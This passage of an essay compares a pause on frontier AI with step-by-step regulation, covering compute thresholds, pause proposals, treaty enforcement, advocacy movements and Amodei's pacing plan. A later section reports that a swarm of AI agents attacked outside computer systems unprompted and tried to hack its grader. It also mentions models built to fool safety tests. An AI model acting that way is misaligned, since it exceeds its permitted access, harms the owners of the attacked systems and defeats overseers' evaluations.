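# A Pause on Frontier AI or Step-by-Step Regulation: Which Is More Tractable, and How Governments Respond to Blunt Measures

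## What is being compared: a pause, step-by-step rules, and the meaning of "tractable"

A pause on frontier AI, also called a moratorium, is a binding halt to building AI models more capable than today's, for a set time or until some condition is met. Under incremental regulation, the more familiar course, a legislature adds duties one at a time while development continues, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents, or letting outsiders test the model. Both concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. People who want AI development restrained disagree about which a government could more easily bring about. Some think a single prohibition is simpler to write and enforce than a growing body of rules. Others think a pause is the hardest thing to ask of a legislature, or expect it to do harm.

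The argument reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The word "pause" has confused the discussion ever since. Later that year, a group of forecasters and activists debated the idea online. According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was.

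### What training involves, and why the law counts operations

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. Language models go through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text, and engineers track its progress by the "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

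A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Nvidia's A100 chip, an example Heim and Koessler use, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take ten thousand of these chips about a year, even if they ran at full speed without stopping. Newer chips are faster, but training runs have also grown, by a factor of about four every year since 2010. The largest probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

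*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can afford this, and that each can do a frontier training run once or twice a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, records data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A government worried about dangerous abilities would rather regulate them directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By contrast, a company can estimate the compute it will use before training begins, and Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it spares small firms. A company that uses less compute to avoid the rule will generally end up with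 a weaker model, which roughly meets the regulator's goal.

Some rules therefore use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which legal duties apply. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

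Both laws let developers exceed the compute threshold but impose duties on those that do. Heim and Koessler think this is the right use of a threshold, because compute is a crude proxy for risk and becomes cruder as training methods become more efficient. Most pause proposals use a similar threshold as a ceiling. The 2023 debaters at least partly agreed that, under a pause, governments would ban models above a threshold such as GPT-4's training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

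### Four choices that define a pause

Pauses differ in what they halt, whom they bind, how long they last and what ends them.

The choice of what to halt probably matters most. Researchers could still look for better methods on small training runs if only large ones were halted, and a halt on release would let a company keep using its newest model in-house, including to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a broader pause, covering AI research and development, as soon as possible. Such a pause requires someone to decide which research counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write such a definition for a milder scheme. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for the definition to track each activity's real effect, and chose to err on the side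 of counting harmless work as capabilities work.

Length and ending are easy to run together. A pause with an end date expires whether or not anything has improved in the meantime. A pause with an exit condition can last for decades if nobody meets the condition. Four proposals show how differently people have filled in the grid:

| Proposal | What stops | For whom | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
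| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | The calendar |
| Conditional pause | Usually, training beyond the current level | One lab, one country or many | Open, once a danger sign appears | Better safety methods, or rivals catching up |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Everyone | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
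| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | Frontier companies | As long as safety work lags | Safety work catching up |

The 2023 letter proposed a halt only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, not on AI development in general. It did not define how to measure "more powerful". The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter did not provide for extending the halt if the protocols were not ready. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures.

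A conditional pause addresses the complaint that a six-month pause might have come at the wrong time. It takes effect only when a stated danger sign appears, such as a test in which a model breaks into other computers or spreads copies of itself. *Pause For Thought* describes a similar idea, the "surgical pause", which would stop development just before dangerous AI arrives, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. The leading developer would pause for nearly as long as its lead lasts, so a developer two years ahead would pause for slightly less than two years. A single leading laboratory could do this without anyone's agreement, but developers may not recognise the right moment or know how long the lead is.

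On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a different request, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Early supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

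The signatories described their proposal in different ways. One, writing in Asia Times, presented it as a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are defensible, because a ban that ends on proof of safety has much the same effect as a very strict safety rule.

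Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), distinguishes it from a pause. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make them behave as intended) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called an actual pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

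There is more than one way to pace AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's account, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving chips from capabilities research to other uses. In its example, a company that would otherwise devote 66 percent of its compute to capabilities research devotes 20 percent to it and 51 percent to external inference, which is the running of finished models for outside customers, and an auditor checks the figures.

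Pacing and pausing differ less than Amodei's wording suggests. A laboratory that reaches one of Pachocki's limits before reaching the milestone has to stop, so each limit works as a small conditional pause. Governments also could not simply impose pacing now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, which do not yet exist. The signatories' employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A company can slow down by itself, and Lotz (2026) reported such a case in November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

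### The ladder of incremental regulation

Step-by-step regulation has a fairly standard order, in which each step gives the government more say than the last. The first step is disclosure, in which developers publish their safety procedures and the tests they run. The second is a duty to report serious safety incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with disclosure. He argues that nobody knew quite what form the risks would take in 2023 and 2024, so detailed rules might well have added paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would first gather the evidence. Anthropic accordingly backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

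By June 2026 Amodei thought that stage was over and argued for the next two steps. Every model above a compute threshold would go to a qualified third party for testing, either a government agency or a private body under government inspection. The testers would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results showed unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

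Licensing is the top rung of step-by-step regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a version in which only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. Like most pauses, licensing acts before training, whereas a power to block release acts once the model already exists. An agency that licensed nobody would have imposed a pause. Licensing still differs from a pause in that the agency considers each developer's case, while a pause is a blunt measure, meaning one that forbids or requires something outright and leaves little room for case-by-case judgement.

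### Four senses of "tractable"

A problem is tractable, in the usage of people who set priorities among causes, if effort makes real headway on it. For a law, headway can fail in four separate places:

- **Adoption:** whether a legislature or government enacts the measure at all.
- **Drafting:** whether lawmakers can write a text that catches what they mean to catch and little else.
- **Enforcement:** whether officials can detect a breach and stop it.
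- **Durability:** whether the measure survives elections, lobbying, lawsuits and technical change for as long as it needs to.

Much of the disagreement over pauses comes from people using "tractable" in these different senses. People who call a pause simple are usually thinking of drafting or enforcement, and people who call it hopeless are usually thinking of adoption, so both can be right.

Executive Order 14110 shows that the scores can differ widely. It was easy to adopt, since President Biden needed only to sign it, and its threshold was a single number. But a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An act of Congress would have been much harder to pass and to repeal.

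### What followed the 2023 letter

No leading laboratory or government adopted the pause that the open letter called for. The organisers of the online debate later that year could not find anyone to argue for the plain six-month version. *Pause For Thought* describes the letter as a watered-down compromise, which people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it compromised between. Most signatories expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have stopped nothing. Looking back in 2026, Amodei thought the idea had made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but now believes that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

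The letter's signatories also asked for regulators to oversee highly capable systems and track large pools of computing power. This request drew less notice than the proposed moratorium, but governments adopted monitoring measures and not the moratorium. Seven months after the letter, the American order introduced reporting requirements for large training runs and computing clusters, and the EU's AI Act followed with its own threshold in 2024. It is hard to say whether the letter influenced these measures.

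As of December 2026, no government has imposed a pause on frontier AI. Proposals for one are before the US Congress, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

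## The case that stopping AI is easier than regulating it

Some people who study AI risk think a halt would be easier to make work than any other serious rule. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, takes this view in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026). He thinks stopping AI would be easier than requiring safety testing, though he often hears people say that governments should require testing because stopping is too hard.

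His claim is narrower than his title, because by "easier" he means an easier way to bring the risks down to an acceptable level. A disclosure law is easier to pass than a treaty, but in his view it wouldn't reduce the risks that far. He also sets politics aside by supposing that states have signed an agreement and asking whether it would hold. He wants to stop more than the pauses described so far would. The treaty he has in mind, set out in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), would take apart the industry that makes AI chips.

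His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety test reduces risk only if developers have to stop when a model fails. A serious testing rule therefore already contains a stop.
2. Nobody yet has tests good enough to decide which models may go ahead.
3. States will not hold back while they suspect rivals of building very powerful AI in secret, so the rule must be international and each side must be able to check on the other.
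4. It is harder to check that a country does only permitted AI work than to check that it does none.
5. A country that keeps chips and models for permitted work can break the agreement quickly. A country without them would need years to rebuild.

Krueger concludes that anyone who doubts states could enforce a stop should expect looser agreements to be even harder to enforce. He sees three coherent positions for people who want international control of AI. The first is that no international rule can appreciably slow AI. The second is that stopping would work, but so would subtler rules that keep more of the benefits. The third, which he thinks is most likely, is that only stopping would work. He deliberately leaves out the position that stopping is too hard and governments should regulate in some other way.

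That omission is hard to defend once politics is considered, because testing rules could be harder to enforce than a stop and still be the only rules that are politically achievable. Krueger's argument is about enforcement and, to some extent, drafting. Because he assumes adoption, his argument can't show that a stop is more tractable overall.

### Does a testing rule already contain a stop?

Krueger is right that a test with no consequences restrains nobody. But enforcing a test requires a much smaller stop than a pause does. When a car fails a crash test, its maker redesigns it while other makers keep selling theirs. An AI regulator could likewise hold back one model until its developer fixed it. The law therefore has to give a serious regulator the power to stop development, but that doesn't show that stopping everyone at once is easier.

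Governments also routinely administer complicated rules of this kind. Medicines agencies judge each drug on its own trials, and aviation authorities certify aircraft design by design. Legislatures pass complicated rules for AI too. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* lists laws in the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, all from a three-year period. The list is evidence that governments adopt such laws, but it provides little evidence of how well anyone enforces them.

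Krueger's best available reply is that medicines agencies work inside one country, where they can demand records, inspect factories and take companies to court. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China. Medicines agencies also have clinical trials, an accepted way to find out whether a drug is safe, and AI has nothing comparable. Krueger writes that testing AI systems "is largely a matter of vibes", and that no set of tests could establish that a model would not "go rogue". Developers can also build a model to fool particular tests, and in a treaty each government would push for tests that favoured its own models. The two governments could require models to pass both sets of tests, but Krueger suspects that fooling a rival's tests would be easier than writing tests nobody can fool.

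One reader of the post drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The reader wants the law to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If nobody can write a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, the requirement blocks that model without a legislated ban. The reader thinks governments could enact such standards in time, while support for a hard pause is far from mature. The requirement would also let the halt end once a developer could make a convincing safety case.

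A government can begin a pause without knowing how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so while that science is missing, the opening clause of a pause is easier to draft than a testing standard. The exit condition raises the same difficulty as the standard, because a government can't responsibly end a pause without that knowledge.

### What inspectors would have to check

Krueger's case is mostly about policing. Large data centres are easy to spot, so outsiders know where many AI chips are today. But while chip factories keep running, a country could secretly divert some of the new chips or build a hidden factory. If the United States really did lose a shipment, China would have to trust that it was telling the truth. A dangerous quantity of chips also becomes easier to hide as chips improve.

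Closing the factories removes much of this problem. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for a halt, says the chip supply chain is so concentrated and complex that a halt is easier than one might expect. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. AI chips are also specialised. Nvidia's H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre, so a government could track such chips without much effect on ordinary computing.

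If a treaty allows some AI work, inspectors also need to know which computations it permits. The simplest list would let people run existing models and forbid any further training. Krueger calls this essentially stopping, but he is not sure it goes far enough. Existing models can do research that yields better tools and better ways of combining them, which makes AI more powerful without further training. If the treaty banned that research, someone could break the job into small, innocent-looking requests. A list that changed over time would be worse, because the two governments would have to keep agreeing on it.

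This admission weakens the case for most pauses, because the arrangement Krueger doubts, in which training stops while existing products keep running, is close to what most people mean by a pause. Inspectors would still have to find the chips, tell training apart from ordinary use, and decide what research to forbid. Ron Bodkin, commenting on a reply to Krueger, raises this objection to a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The treaty would cover clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s, but Bodkin says it still has no way to catch training spread over many small sites. He also asks where to draw the line on better hardware, general improvements to algorithms, or computational neuroscience.

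So the simplicity Krueger claims applies fully to dismantling the chip industry but only partly to an ordinary pause. Dismantling would sacrifice far more, since people would eventually lose AI services they already use. Krueger replies that an agreement that keeps more of the benefits is no better if it doesn't work.

His point about the speed of cheating is stronger, because it doesn't depend on inspectors catching everything. If both countries keep their chips and models, either can announce that it is leaving the treaty and begin the banned work at once. Training a more powerful model might take months, adjusting an existing one might take days, and using one in a forbidden way takes seconds. The other side would have to respond just as fast, possibly by force. If neither side had the supply chain, a violator would have to rebuild it first, and diplomats would probably have years to talk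 it out of doing so.

In *Treaties regulations and research can be complements* (2026), the reply Bodkin was commenting on, David Manheim mostly agrees with Krueger but dislikes how he set stopping AI against regulating it. Manheim argues that fraud, discrimination and liability are matters for domestic law, while a race between great powers needs a treaty. Domestic regulation can also supply audits and enforcement that a treaty would use. Krueger answered that he hadn't meant to set the two against each other. He thinks stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because countries that no longer fear falling behind can regulate according to their own values.

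### The comparison with weapons bans

People who want a halt often point to arms control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of the world's nations have ratified. He concedes that both are imperfect but thinks they have made the world safer. Some supporters of a pause go further and say that banning a weapon outright is easier than limiting how many a country may hold.

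A ban can be easier to verify than a limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, so after the deadline for destroying them, even one was a violation and nobody had to count. But numerical limits have also worked. The START treaties capped nuclear arsenals, and, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

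The Chemical Weapons Convention is also complicated. Many chemicals used in weapons have civilian uses, so besides banning the weapons, the treaty sorts chemicals into schedules and requires countries to declare what their factories produce and allow inspections of commercial plants. A treaty on AI chips would probably also need extensive regulation, because the same chips run both harmless and dangerous programs.

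Whether states accepted a ban seems to have depended more on how much they wanted the weapon than on how simple the rule was. Gas is unpredictable and much less effective against troops with masks and protective suits, so most armies lost little by giving it up. Nuclear-armed states value their weapons highly, and none has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, although it is about as blunt as a weapons rule can be. Hunt also mentions the Ottawa Treaty, a simple ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 five of its European members gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia and wanted the option of using mines again.

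This weakens the comparison, since AI is extremely useful. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries are trying to advance, though it accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses. Hunt answers that no nation has an interest in losing control of a military system, because that system would endanger the country that built it. Krueger accepts that AI could give one nation control over the future, so he can't argue that states have little to gain from it. The weapons bans therefore provide some evidence that a halt could be enforced. But unless governments come to believe that they could not control what they were building, the bans don't help show that they would adopt one.

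### One demand for a movement

Campaigners can't set adoption aside as Krueger does. PauseAI, a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, asks for a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. They think politicians already hear convincing arguments but lack voters who will reward them for acting.

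Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" to organise those voters, because people won't rally behind a hedged list of policies. "Regulate AI" covers many measures, some of which conflict, and campaigners think "pause AI" is much harder to misread. It is also easy to turn into a request to a particular government. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes wants Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and the British prime minister to convene a summit on such a treaty.

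Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, adds that a precise demand protects the movement. A politician or company can more easily take over a group with vague aims, because its members may not notice that its purpose has changed. He also thinks organised voters make a policy last. When critics pointed out that the US government had acted against Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 with no mass movement behind it, Fournes replied that another executive could undo such an action just as quickly if it had no constituency. The early revocation of Executive Order 14110 supports his point.

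In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht thinks a fixed demand is a liability in AI because the useful policies keep changing. If people had built a movement around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its demand would have been unworkable by the time he wrote. A small group of experts can switch to a better policy, but members of a mass movement tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal, and they split. Leicht also doubts that such a movement would stay focused on AI safety. Many people would join because they worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and the movement could end up campaigning on those issues instead.

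Leicht's main example partly supports the other side. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different reasons behind one policy, and it won. Its failure to carry those supporters to other causes came only afterwards. This suggests that a single demand helps get a policy adopted, provided it is still the right demand when the chance comes. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. Leicht thinks a mass movement can't change course in that way.

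A call to "pause AI" will become outdated more slowly than a call for a particular compute threshold, since whoever drafts the law can choose the number later. But the slogan doesn't make the drafting any easier, because drafters still have to decide whether research stops along with training and what would end the halt. Da Rui and Fournes mostly leave those questions to policy organisations.

There is too little evidence so far to test their theory. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its largest protest drew 300 people. The campaigners have also split, despite sharing one demand. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) records that the international group publicly broke with the leadership of PauseAI US, headed by Holly Elmore, mainly over attacks on individuals' character.

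### Why supporters want a pause soon

Many people who favour a pause want it later. Some want the surgical pause described earlier. Others think governments have the patience for only one short halt and shouldn't waste it, or fear a public backlash if a pause comes before any visible disaster. Those who want a pause as soon as possible reply that it would take time to arrange, because governments would have to negotiate, set up inspections and find the chips, all while models kept improving. They add that nobody could reliably time the halt to the last safe moment.

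They also argue that one pause would make the next easier, because officials would already have the machinery and voters would have seen that a government can stop a technology they had thought unstoppable. This is plausible but uncertain. Covid restrictions gave governments practice but also left many people hostile to a repeat. Halting AI training would disrupt far fewer lives than a lockdown did, so it might cause less resentment. Still, an early pause that seemed pointless could use up goodwill, and there is no good evidence on which effect would be stronger.

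The action against Fable suggests that the US government, at least, can act quickly to restrain AI development at home. A treaty with China would take much longer. Delay also makes stopping harder, because a model that could do most human work would earn enormous sums, and companies would fight hard to keep developing it. Mass unemployment, however, might lead voters to support stopping.

Krueger worries that if governments act too late, they might gradually adopt mass surveillance to contain dangerous AI as it became cheap to build, or bomb data centres if a disaster took them by surprise. Krueger says that dismantling the chip supply chain now would require nothing close to mass surveillance, but that the plan becomes less effective with every year of delay.

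Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, has examined the drawbacks of delay in the most detail. He asks whether governments could still stop AI if they decided to later, and takes no position on whether they should stop it today. The regime he has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective, but people could keep using existing models.

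That regime works because training needs so much hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Governments can hope to monitor the large training sites but would struggle to monitor every small cluster, so they need to act before anyone trains a model too dangerous to run freely.

Several trends erode this advantage. Smugglers and ordinary buyers spread chips to more places, and states may hide some in military sites. Researchers are learning to train one model across many separate clusters, each perhaps too small to attract inspectors' attention. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the low rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. At the high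 rate, it would take about 5 × 10²⁰, which one of the A100 chips described earlier could do in under three weeks. Few people would expect the high rate to last that long, but even the low one would force governments to keep lowering the threshold.

The worst case is that a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model before any of this is in place. By that Barnett means a model that could cause such harm itself or help build one that could. Deleting it would not settle the matter. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and developers make many copies in the ordinary course of training, so no government could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Barnett sorts 15 such developments by how easily governments could undo them:

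| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new training methods, or gains from running models for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
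| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, and all five of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. A government can change its mind about inspections, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm. If governments wait until a pause is popular, it could therefore be too late to enforce one. Barnett adds that there may be no warning, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

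Barnett's paper is an argument about mechanisms and gives no odds or dates, so governments can't use it to estimate how long they have to act. It supports acting early on grounds of enforcement and durability, but it does little to make adoption easier, and Barnett himself thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today.

For now, Barnett asks governments for much milder measures than a halt. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and start sharing information with rivals. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and hardware, and might also face outside audits or resident inspectors. He expects that governments would need largely the same tools to slow or steer AI as to stop it. Several of these measures are familiar steps in incremental regulation, so a government that accepted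 his case for keeping a halt possible would begin by regulating.

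## The case for regulating step by step

Political scientists defended policy-making in small steps decades before anyone proposed it for AI. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who must form a policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list every value at stake, including full employment, business profits and people's savings, and calculate how much of one is worth a given amount of another. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing government controls.

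Lindblom thought nobody could do this. Officials lack the time and the information, citizens disagree about values, and people often discover what they value only when they choose between particular policies. Theories are also too weak to predict the effects of a large change. But officials do know roughly how the present policy is working, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from it, pick one and watch what happens.

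Regulating step by step makes mistakes less harmful. Officials have some evidence from earlier steps of what similar ones will do, and they can test their earlier predictions as they take each new one. If a step turns out badly, they can often reverse it before it does lasting damage. Small steps also make agreement easier, because people can support the same change for different reasons. In one of Lindblom's examples, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives hoped it would weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. A law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests can likewise win support from people who worry about jobs and people who worry about weapons.

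Lindblom conceded that officials who look only one step ahead will sometimes miss an excellent policy that is very different from the present one. According to *Incrementalism*, a later assessment of the theory, his method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though its main rules of thumb thrive in many fields.

### Errors that nobody can undo

The argument depends on officials noticing an error in time to correct it. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, agree that people need trial and error to handle complex problems, but name several conditions that weaken it. A single trial may expose billions of people. The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out. Evidence of harm may arrive late, and for the pesticide DDT it took about 25 years to become persuasive. There may also be too many hazards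 to watch, since American companies were selling more than 60,000 chemicals when the book was written.

Frontier AI meets at least the first two conditions. Companies release one model to users all over the world, and nobody can recall its parameters once people have downloaded them. Barnett considers some developments almost impossible to undo, such as the discovery of better algorithms, and a later step could not correct errors of this kind.

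Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the United States had botched the regulation of dangerous technologies, but they found no catastrophes there and "a surprisingly intelligent process". In several of the five cases they studied, regulators required protections that would limit the damage if prevention failed, assumed the worst where they were unsure, and ordered tests early rather than simply waiting for accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, managers, operators, maintenance staff and designers had all made mistakes, yet people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 percent of their yearly background radiation.

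This is encouraging evidence for careful steps, though Morone and Woodhouse accept that luck may explain some of the record and that some harms may not have appeared yet. The evidence also comes from technologies that are easier to contain than an AI model, since a nuclear reactor, for example, stays where it was built.

Lindblom's reasoning can also favour a pause over regulation. If a government can lift a mistaken pause but can't recall a dangerous model, the pause is easier to correct. People who expect a pause to have lasting bad effects would disagree.

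### From disclosure to a power to block

Amodei's June 2026 essay applies much the same reasoning to AI. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. He saw disclosure laws as a way to learn about the risks before legislators committed to detailed rules.

Amodei drew this lesson partly from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He writes that a company that fixes a list of requirements for future models may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, and then discover that the list left out some of the biggest risks. A statute would be much harder to rewrite than a voluntary policy. He also thought stricter laws had little chance of passing in 2023 and 2024, when most politicians saw AI as another consumer app. Anthropic therefore backed measures that would keep options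 open, including disclosure, export controls on chips, and data collection on jobs.

He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought dangerous biological abilities might soon follow. His plan for compulsory testing would let the government block or reverse a release. To prevent officials from abusing that power, he would confine it to the four named dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft.

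Amodei thought the most powerful AI systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need tougher control, but he didn't think governments should impose it yet. He wanted them to regulate the dangers now emerging and prepare to respond faster to the next ones.

Aviation is a better guide to some of these dangers than to others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies manage risks more easily when they understand what causes the harm, even if the technology is new. Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer system by giving it one to attack. Loss of control is much harder to test, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. A power to reverse releases would also be limited, because the government could order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers but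 could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### From testing to pacing

Three months later, in September 2026, Amodei concluded that testing and risk prevention were no longer enough unless companies also slowed down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

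His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
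2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

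Training would continue throughout. The leaders of several rival companies welcomed the idea, but some critics suspect it would protect the companies already ahead.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the extra time would have done little for safety research. Models then could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

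This is a good argument about research, but a pause can also give governments time. Even if the models were weak, governments could have started setting up the regulators and monitoring that the 2023 letter also requested. Six months would have been very short for this, but Amodei now values slower progress partly because the public needs time to deliberate, and that reason also applied in 2023.

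### A pause with a trigger

A conditional pause combines the two approaches, since ordinary rules apply until a danger sign triggers the pause. One participant in the 2023 online debate, who preferred this to a blanket ban, gave the example of testing whether a model can do the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. If it could complete, say, 80 percent of them with 80 percent reliability, the developer would have to pause until it could show that the danger would not arise.

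Like supporters of the surgical pause, the participant wanted researchers to work with stronger models during the halt, and added that officials would by then have experience handling them. Clearer evidence of danger should also make governments willing to halt development for longer. Most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so the remaining dispute is over what counts as very dangerous. A conditional pause should be easier to enact because no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

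The same participant listed what an unconditional pause does better:

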